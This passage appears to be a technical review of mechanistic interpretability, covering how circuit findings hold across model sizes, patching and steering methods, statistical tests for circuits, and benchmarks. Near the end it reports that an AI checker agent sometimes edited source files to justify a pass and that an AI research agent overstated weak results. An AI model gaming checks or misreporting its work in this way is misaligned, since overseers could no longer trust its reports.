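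Most of these problems also occur in GPT-2 small, where the name movers have large direct effects but removing them barely lowers the logit difference. The Chinchilla study therefore shows that the problems persist at 70 billion parameters, but not that they get worse.

Lieberum and colleagues started with direct effects, so they had to patch only 45 of the 5,200 components. But this approach misses any component that works entirely through later layers. They had to search separately with path patching to find more of the heads that feed the circuit, and they left much of the earlier circuit unexplored.

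### More parts, but often the same algorithm

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled comparison. They used the Pythia models, which share their training data and basic design. They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens, and measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. To find each circuit, they scored the model's connections with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

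Circuits in larger models contained more heads and MLP layers. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.60 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and agreement, and 0.90 for greater-than. However, the Pythia family has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result is significant.

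A higher head count also doesn't mean the computation is less concentrated. Pythia-160M has 144 heads and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024. If a hypothetical circuit grew from 20 heads in the smaller model to 100 in the larger, it would have five times as many heads, but its share of the model's heads would fall from 14% to 10%. The share is a better measure of whether the model concentrates the task in a few places, though the count still matters to someone who has to explain every head.

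The algorithm changed less with model size than the components that implement it. Tigges and colleagues worked out Pythia-160M's IOI circuit by hand, then tested whether larger models relied on the same steps. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could supply the same input. These ratios were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

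Pythia-160M, however, has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads in Pythia help the right answer by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small hurt the right answer. A small model can therefore be a good guide to the steps a larger one uses on IOI, but not to exactly which types of head carry them out. Tigges and colleagues warn that the similarity may not hold for harder tasks, because those allow more solutions.

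### Does shared attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a model's attention design is a better predictor than its size of how concentrated its circuits are. In ordinary attention, each head has its own keys and values, but in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each one.

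Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the shared kind. The table shows how many heads had to be ablated to cause 80% of the possible damage. The study tested each family on facts that all its tested models could recall.

| Model | IOI | Copying random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
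| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Neither family shows a steady trend with size across all three tasks. The gap between the families is very large on copying and facts but much smaller on IOI. The paper describes circuits in ordinary-attention models as spread over tens to hundreds of heads, but on IOI the Pythia models needed only two to five ablations.

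Shared attention may not cause the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods. The prompts differed too, because Pythia completed ordinary sentences about facts while Qwen answered questions. A proper test would compare matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

The location of the most important heads is another problem. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the top head for both IOI and facts was in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer can use that layer's output, so zeroing part of it could damage almost anything the model does. The control for IOI was a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, and zeroing it did no harm. This shows that zeroing a head doesn't always break the model, but not that the layer 0 head is specific to IOI. Better controls would be to zero other heads in layer 0 and measure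 how much the original ablation harms predictions on ordinary text.

In the two smaller Qwen models, removing the top head made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. This does not establish specific damage to the IOI mechanism. A model that had lost all information about the names should favor neither, but the wrong name appears twice in the sentence, so a damaged model that merely tends to repeat the sentence's most common words would favor it too.

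The ablation counts may not be comparable either. If an ablation zeroes a value head, it disrupts six or seven query heads in these Qwen models, where query heads share value heads, but only one in Pythia.

The paper's text and table also disagree. The number of ablations needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is eight in the text but one in the table. The larger number supports the claim that circuits suddenly collapse to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text also attributes a 97.2% drop in accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to one key-value head, while the table gives the same figure for ablating every head in layer 0.

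The hypothesis is reasonable, since sharing keys and values could well create bottlenecks, but this experiment can't show how large the effect is. It does give some reason to doubt that parameter count is the main cause of diffuse circuits.

### Are results on larger models less stable?

Whether the problem grows with model size seems to depend on which kind of stability researchers measure. Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit's components with those at earlier checkpoints and found that circuits in larger Pythia models usually changed less. In Pythia-160M, attention head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed roughly the same.

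Other results suggest instead that the problem grows with model size. Resampling the prompts changed circuits more in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, and on some prompts the noising and denoising rankings agreed less in the larger GPT-2 models. But the Llama comparison changes the model family as well as the size, and the experiments all measure different things. For example, a circuit can stay similar through training and still depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

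In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether findings about steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour, hold across models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods they tested are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector is the whole residual stream copied from one layer of a run that included examples.

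The table compares each method's accuracy without examples to the model's ordinary accuracy with five examples. It shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

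These figures overstate how well the methods perform, because the researchers picked the best layer and other settings after seeing the scores. A method that needs different settings for every model and task is also hard to use on a new model or task.

The failures did not simply increase with size. Function vectors showed almost no pattern across models, while task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues also found no link with architecture, including the number of key-value heads. That is another reason for caution, but it doesn't refute Venkatesh, since a concentrated circuit isn't necessarily easy to steer.

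The number of heads needed also varied with the task, so model size alone does not account for it. In Mistral 7B v0.3, a function vector for naming a country's capital had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model. Translation from English usually needed more heads than translation into English.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of early and late layers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. It made no difference in Llama 3 at 8 or 70 billion parameters, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, but in the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, right and wrong answers usually became likely at the same late layer,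 so the early layers provided little useful contrast.

Some simpler findings do carry over between sizes. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found a direction in one model that makes it refuse requests, then used a linear map to translate that direction into another model's residual stream. To learn the map, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts. They tested the translated direction by adding it while the second model answered harmless requests.

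On average, the translated direction caused 102% as much extra refusal as the second model's own direction, while control directions caused at most 1%. The difference in size between the models hardly mattered. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and a direction from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model.

This success depended on the prompts used to learn the map. The average fell to 54% when the map was learned from ordinary questions alone, but adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests restored it. The averages leave out Mistral 7B as a target because its own refusal direction didn't work well enough. Still, the result is good evidence that a broad feature such as refusal can be found reliably in models of very different sizes. It doesn't show which heads produce the feature, so results for circuits could still be much less stable.

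### Are the parts harder to interpret?

Researchers have partly interpreted the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, a large model. At the end of a multiple-choice prompt, these heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the heads look for the *N*th item in a list. They reduced each head's queries and keys to three dimensions, and the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions.

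They then changed the prompts to see what those three dimensions represented. Removing the introduction or changing the separators between answers made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of prediction error. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but Chinchilla did badly on those prompts anyway, so that test is less informative. The heads apparently use both an answer's position in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

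Small models also yield partial explanations like this one. In GPT-2 small, an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit found on ordinary names failed on labels such as "Person X". The Chinchilla result may therefore be due more to testing an explanation on unfamiliar prompts than to model size.

Larger models can also be harder to interpret because they may contain mechanisms that small ones lack. Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always produced "a", even when the noun required "an", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

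In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active when the model chose the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model got right, and making them five times as strong made it more likely in cases the model got wrong. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, but far fewer of them were active when the models made mistakes. In this case, the larger model gave clearer evidence of the mechanism than the smaller ones did.

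Failed replications are also hard to interpret when a mechanism emerges with size. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Features for possible rhyming words were active at the newline before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. The researchers suppressed those features and added others at each position in turn, and the ending changed only when they did this at the newline.

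Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked at a single position, as in Haiku. But that position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, right next to where the model had to write the rhyming word. The effect was large enough to change the text much in only two combinations. Steering in random directions also had the most influence at the end of the prompt, so the location of the peak isn't evidence of a plan.

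Jacopin then steered the models at the newline and had them write a whole line. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line 703 times out of 720, but the rhyme at the end did not reliably change. Steering at the newline thus changed the line, as it had in Anthropic's experiment, but the test did not reproduce the mechanism Anthropic reported.

The transcoders might have missed the plan, so Jacopin also ran a test without them. He replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with activations from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with this patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be chance.

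This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a usable plan at the newline on these poems. It is much weaker evidence about Haiku, which Jacopin estimates is roughly 100 to 1,000 times the size of the open models. The small models may compute the rhyme only when it is needed. Hanna and Ameisen found something like this in Qwen3, which attends to the end of the first line shortly before finishing the second. A model that does this could still use the original rhyming word after someone replaced only the newline.

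Even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed little long-range planning. Steering at the end of the first line could change the model's rhyme, but the words it wrote before the rhyme fit the new one no better than the original words did. No experiment has yet identified the size at which Haiku's mechanism appears, or shown that size explains the difference between the models. Haiku also had different training and a much larger transcoder.

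Interpretability methods can fail on difficult tasks even when the model is small. Tan and colleagues collected failures on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agentic tasks, maths and programming. In each answer, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to a correct answer. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. They found a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

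For these cases, the researchers estimated how much each earlier token had contributed to the wrong choice. In most of the usable cases on three benchmarks, a map of the input tokens was enough to suggest a cause, such as the model giving too little weight to an instruction. A large share of the maths failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced contributions through the layers.

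They also tested models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on cases where a 0.6-billion-parameter model had failed to follow instructions. The larger models got most of these cases right, and the instruction now counted against the wrong token. Within this small range of sizes, the explanations did not become harder to read as the models grew. The greater obstacle was that many real failures can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens.

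### Frontier models and mixtures of experts

None of these studies compares a frontier model with smaller versions trained in the same way. The Claude 3.5 Haiku work shows that a laboratory can get detailed causal evidence from a commercial model, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Jacopin points out that both the model and its 30-million-feature transcoder are private, and that Anthropic didn't report how strongly it steered the model. Anthropic found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some plans.

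A laboratory could test the effect of model size by running the same experiment on several of its own models, with matched training but different sizes. It would need to report how often the method failed and how much the results changed with new prompts. A single successful case in a large model doesn't provide this information.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as OLMoE, raise a separate problem. They have several MLPs, called experts, in place of a single MLP layer. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. Patching an earlier component can therefore change which experts run.

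Suppose a router scores two experts at 2.0 and 1.9, and the model runs only the one with the higher score. Patching an attention head raises the second score by 0.2, so the second expert replaces the first. If the first would have added 1.0 to the logit difference and the second subtracts 0.5, the switch lowers the difference by 1.5, even if the head contributes almost nothing directly to the answer. On another prompt, where the scores are 3.0 and 1.0, the same patch doesn't change which expert runs. The head's measured importance could therefore vary greatly between two very similar prompts.

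Gradient estimates such as attribution patching would miss a switch between experts, because the choice of expert stays the same under very small changes and then shifts abruptly under larger ones. Mean ablation also becomes ambiguous, because a researcher can average an expert's output over all tokens, counting it as zero when the expert doesn't run, or over only the tokens the router sends to it.

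An experimenter can separate the two effects by running the patch twice, once letting the router choose the experts and once keeping the experts from the unpatched run. The difference between the results is the effect of switching experts. As with freezing later layers, which run to use depends on the purpose. The free run is a better guide to how a deployed model would behave, while the fixed run is a better guide to how the component affects the computation when the experts stay the same.

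All of the size comparisons above used models without experts, so they can't show how often patches change the routing or whether this happens more in larger models. The OLMoE results from the random-head controls don't show this either, because accuracy after an ablation reflects both the loss of the heads and any change in which experts the model uses.

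## How to design a study whose result can be trusted

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an attention head, such as name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, moves the name to the output. Any single experiment on the head can mislead, so the study needs several that could go wrong in different ways.

### Eight steps for one claim

Saying that H "moves the name to the output" makes three claims: H reads the name's position, what H writes raises that name's logit, and the model's answer depends on this. For each claim, the researcher should first write down a result that would refute it. If blocking H's attention to "Mary" doesn't change what H writes, H gets the name from somewhere else. If H raises the logit of "Mary" just as much in a sentence about Alice and Bob, it isn't copying from the prompt. If removing H and every plausible backup leaves the answer unchanged, the model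 doesn't depend on them.

The wording also has to match the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments can support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which asks whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Their example is refusal:

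- If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there. The layer may not compute it.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. They may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).
- If a particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that had jailbroken it, that shows nothing about other prompts.

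Joshi's group considers claims of the third kind largely unverifiable without extra supervision. That seems too strong for simple cases, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a chosen activation changed. But a rerun can't show that the changed activation represents the concept the researcher has in mind.

Few papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. They had picked the ten deliberately, but a further audit with a sample of 30 and two human coders gave a similar result. They want researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For head H, one assumption is that a patch works through the model's normal mechanism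 and not a hidden pathway.

Next, the researcher fixes the second prompt, the replacement value, the score and the cut-off before seeing any results. The second prompt should have different names in the same positions, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Alice gave a book to". Changing only who gives the book would mainly test how the model chooses between the names. A suitable score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Bob", and the researcher also reports each logit separately.

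The third step is to shortlist heads using methods that need little compute: attention maps, direct effects and attribution patching, with a second-order correction where an estimate looks unreliable. A random sample of the rejected heads is worth patching too, in case the screening missed something.

The researcher then patches the shortlisted heads exactly, in both directions. Vaidyanathan's group found that denoising head 9.9 had a large effect and noising it had a small one. So 9.9 can move the name to the output, but GPT-2 small performs almost as well without it when the other heads are working.

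That makes group ablation essential, and the group has to include the suspected backups as well as the three name movers.

The last three steps test how far the result extends. First, the researcher resamples and rewords the prompts, reporting results for each template separately. If the study scores connections, CEAP can make the results vary less between samples. Next, the researcher runs controls on many random sets of heads from the same layers, and on networks with random weights if the study uses a probe or another learned tool. Finally, the researcher runs the finished analysis once on templates not used to design it, then on a second model. The second model won't have an equivalent "head 9.9", so the researcher must decide in advance which tests a head has to pass to count as the same kind.

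| Step | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its refutation | A conclusion that could fit any result | A rival explanation nobody has considered |
| Fix the comparison | Picking whichever settings look best | A prompt pair that leaves out part of the mechanism |
| Screen cheaply | Overlooking a head nobody suspected | Saturated attention, or effects that cancel out |
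| Patch exactly in both directions | Bad estimates, and effects that depend on the rest of the model | Hidden pathways |
| Ablate groups | Backups that conceal a loss | Backups left out of the group |
| Resample and reword | Results that depend on a few prompts or one template | A mistake that recurs on every prompt |
| Run null controls | Effects that random heads or untrained networks also show | Two rival explanations that both beat the control |
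| Use held-out prompts and a second model | Overfitting, and claims that are too broad | A flaw in the method that affects every test |

The published results support a fairly narrow claim about head 9.9. On IOI sentences, it copies the indirect object's name to the output, but other heads can do most of this copying without it.

### Error bars for connections and circuits

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of prompts. For the average effect of one connection over 500 prompts, it works like this:

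1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the connection's effect over the new set.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the average effect is 0.30 and the range is 0.12 to 0.47, the connection probably helps, but the researcher can't conclude that it matters more than one with an average of 0.25. If the prompts come from several templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, because 100 sentences from the same template aren't 100 independent tests.

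To test whether a circuit is stable, the researcher has to rerun the entire search on each resampled dataset, then measure how often each connection appears and how much the circuits overlap. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A circuit that doesn't meet this standard can still be published with a warning about its structure.

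They call the threshold tentative and have no evidence that circuits above it are more accurate. Their own circuits would fall below it in all five settings compared earlier, but the trivial one-connection circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small would pass, as would a search that makes the same mistake on every sample.

Reporting how often each connection appears across resamples is therefore more useful than reporting a pass or fail. A hundred resamples give a rough estimate of that frequency, with a standard error of at most five percentage points, but they are too few to estimate the ends of a 95% range precisely, because only two or three resamples lie beyond each end.

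### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A stable circuit may still be a poor description of the model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
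- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should do more damage than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. The test corrects for the number of connections it examines.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
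|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures are the most informative. Shi's group could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half in the greater-than circuit, with little change in faithfulness. The equivalence test is harder to interpret because it ignores the size of each difference. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest.

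A circuit can also pass because the data are weak, since it passes each of these tests unless there is enough evidence against it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. A study that reports a pass should therefore show that its sample was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

Another test compared the circuits with random ones. For a circuit to pass, there had to be evidence, at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. In a sample of 100 random circuits, that means beating at least 96. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, although they don't fit the ideal.

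Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage on IOI and greater-than than ablating the circuit alone. This anomaly did not occur with zero ablation. Vaidyanathan's group later traced the same pattern in IOI to heads outside the circuit.

### Models with known circuits

Researchers can check a method directly if they already know which circuit it should find. Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, and most of the models lack the interactions between components found in real models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small trained transformers that are more realistic but still have known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

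The researchers assign each step of the known algorithm to its own part of the new transformer. During training, they replace a step's value with its value from another input, make the matching swap in the transformer, and penalise any difference between the algorithm's output and the transformer's. They also swap the activations of parts outside the circuit and penalise any effect on the answer. Without this second penalty, those parts influenced the output.

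The weights of the resulting models look much more like those of normally trained networks. But the known circuits may not be exact, because some parts outside them have an effect under zero ablation, although none do under mean ablation.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the true circuit above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand hadn't separated the two. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. The researchers noticed that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy, so EAP's poor result may partly reflect how they made the models.

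### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB mainly tests methods on natural models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its four main tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark calculates their faithfulness from logit differences:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

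The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but CMD is 0.2 because none of them does.

The first column of numbers shows how well each method ranked the true connections in a small model trained to have a known IOI circuit, on the same scale as InterpBench. The other columns show CMD for three combinations of model and task. The last two rows are from a 2025 competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

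| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
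| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Only connections with a stable sign | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best across the two measures. Surprisingly, exact patching was excellent on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Too few examples alone would push the score towards 0.5, so its score of 0.28 suggests a systematic problem. But this is one small model, and even random scoring got 0.44 rather than 0.5.

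A method can get a good CMD even if it does poorly on small circuits, the ones people hope to understand. The formula gives every circuit size equal weight, so circuits with up to 5% of the connections account for only a twentieth of the range. A method could miss 60% of the model's preference at all of those sizes and still score about 0.04 if its larger circuits were perfect.

Arad and colleagues conclude that the 2025 competition had no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of four search methods and got the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A value that high means the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so they describe the model's normal computation poorly. Another team used the bootstrap to discard connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and also changed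 how it selected the rest. This worked well on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third team scored whole paths through the model and got a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen2.5.

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. DAS did best among the original methods, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. In the competition, nonlinear versions of DAS raised the average score for the country variable in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70%. Flexible maps like these can also find variables the model doesn't use, so Arad's group asks for further checks.

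### Does success carry over to natural models?

Success on a model with a known circuit shows that the code works and that the method can find at least one kind of mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large language model, because each InterpBench model is tiny and does only one task. A method can also do poorly on InterpBench and still do well on natural models. Plain EAP did poorly on the benchmark, perhaps because the gradients there are unusually small, but its CMD on natural models was often close to the best. Gupta's group is therefore too strict in treating the benchmark as a minimum standard on the grounds that a method that fails on such simple models should also fail on advanced ones.

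MIB has the opposite weakness. Its models are real, but nobody knows their true circuits, so it scores circuits by one particular patching test. As the researchers expected, circuits found using the same kind of replacement as the test scored higher than those found using mean ablation. Low scores can also be ambiguous. No method convincingly found the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, possibly because the models don't have it.

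A study that introduces a new method should therefore report both kinds of test. It can also plant a known pathway in a pretrained model, as Liu and Chen did, to check the method against a correct answer in a realistic network.

### Checking the research itself

Even a well-designed study can report something its code didn't do. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project's report, reruns its code and completes a checklist. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the data.

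The worst example was an AI agent's replication of the IOI study. The agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. Another AI agent claimed to have found a circuit for unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. The human projects had problems too, including a repository with no code for two sets of experiments reported in the paper.

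The headline percentages overstate the problem because they include missing software packages and count an item as a failure if any of three automated runs failed it. The checker found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, plus 51 that they missed. But the reviewers were three of the study's own researchers, and only one reviewed each project. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. Rerunning the code is still clearly worthwhile, because versions of the checker that couldn't do so agreed with the reviewers only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full version.

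However, a method can reproduce a published circuit and still be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that explained the components of six published circuits. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but closer inspection revealed problems with using the published explanations to judge correctness.

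The published description can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still suit some IOI sentences, but it is too simple as a general description. Shi's results raise a similar concern about circuits. If a fifth of the connections in the published IOI circuit are unnecessary, a method that correctly leaves them out will score lower for disagreeing with it.

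The other problem is that Claude may remember the answer from its training. Without running any experiments, it could name all three name mover heads and all four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed more and more shuffled data into the results it received. Its accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled share passed 70%, so it was using the evidence at least to some extent. Below that level, they couldn't tell whether it was working out the answer despite the noise or remembering it.

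One proposed test needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the published groups of IOI heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method is promising, but it could also group heads whose only similarity is that they do little on the test prompts.

### Is usefulness a better test?

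Some researchers take a pragmatic view and judge an interpretability tool by how well it works on a measurable task, such as making a model refuse harmful requests. To them, it doesn't matter whether the tool's explanation is the only correct one.

Some impressive evidence supports this view. Joshi and colleagues, who favour causal standards, acknowledge that concepts found through interpretability have helped chess grandmasters improve and that steering can induce refusal. Armstrong's group also transferred refusal directions between models of very different sizes without knowing which attention heads produce refusal. Practical tests can settle comparisons between methods too. Sparse autoencoders performed poorly against simple baselines on the steering benchmark AxBench, and researchers could show this without knowing the true list of features in any model.

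Joshi's group replies that success on one test doesn't show when the tool will stop working. For example, a probe may predict a behaviour accurately even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change it. They see causal analysis as a way to work out which successes should hold under new conditions.

Usefulness is probably the better test when researchers can try a tool under the conditions in which people will use it. For example, they can run a filter for harmful requests and a simple classifier on the same thousands of new requests. If the filter catches more harmful requests with no more false alarms, it is worth using, whatever its mechanism. The case for testing usefulness is weaker when behaviours are rare or hidden. An ablation will pass the practical test and still fail after release if a backup for the ablated circuit takes over only on prompts that nobody thought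 to test.
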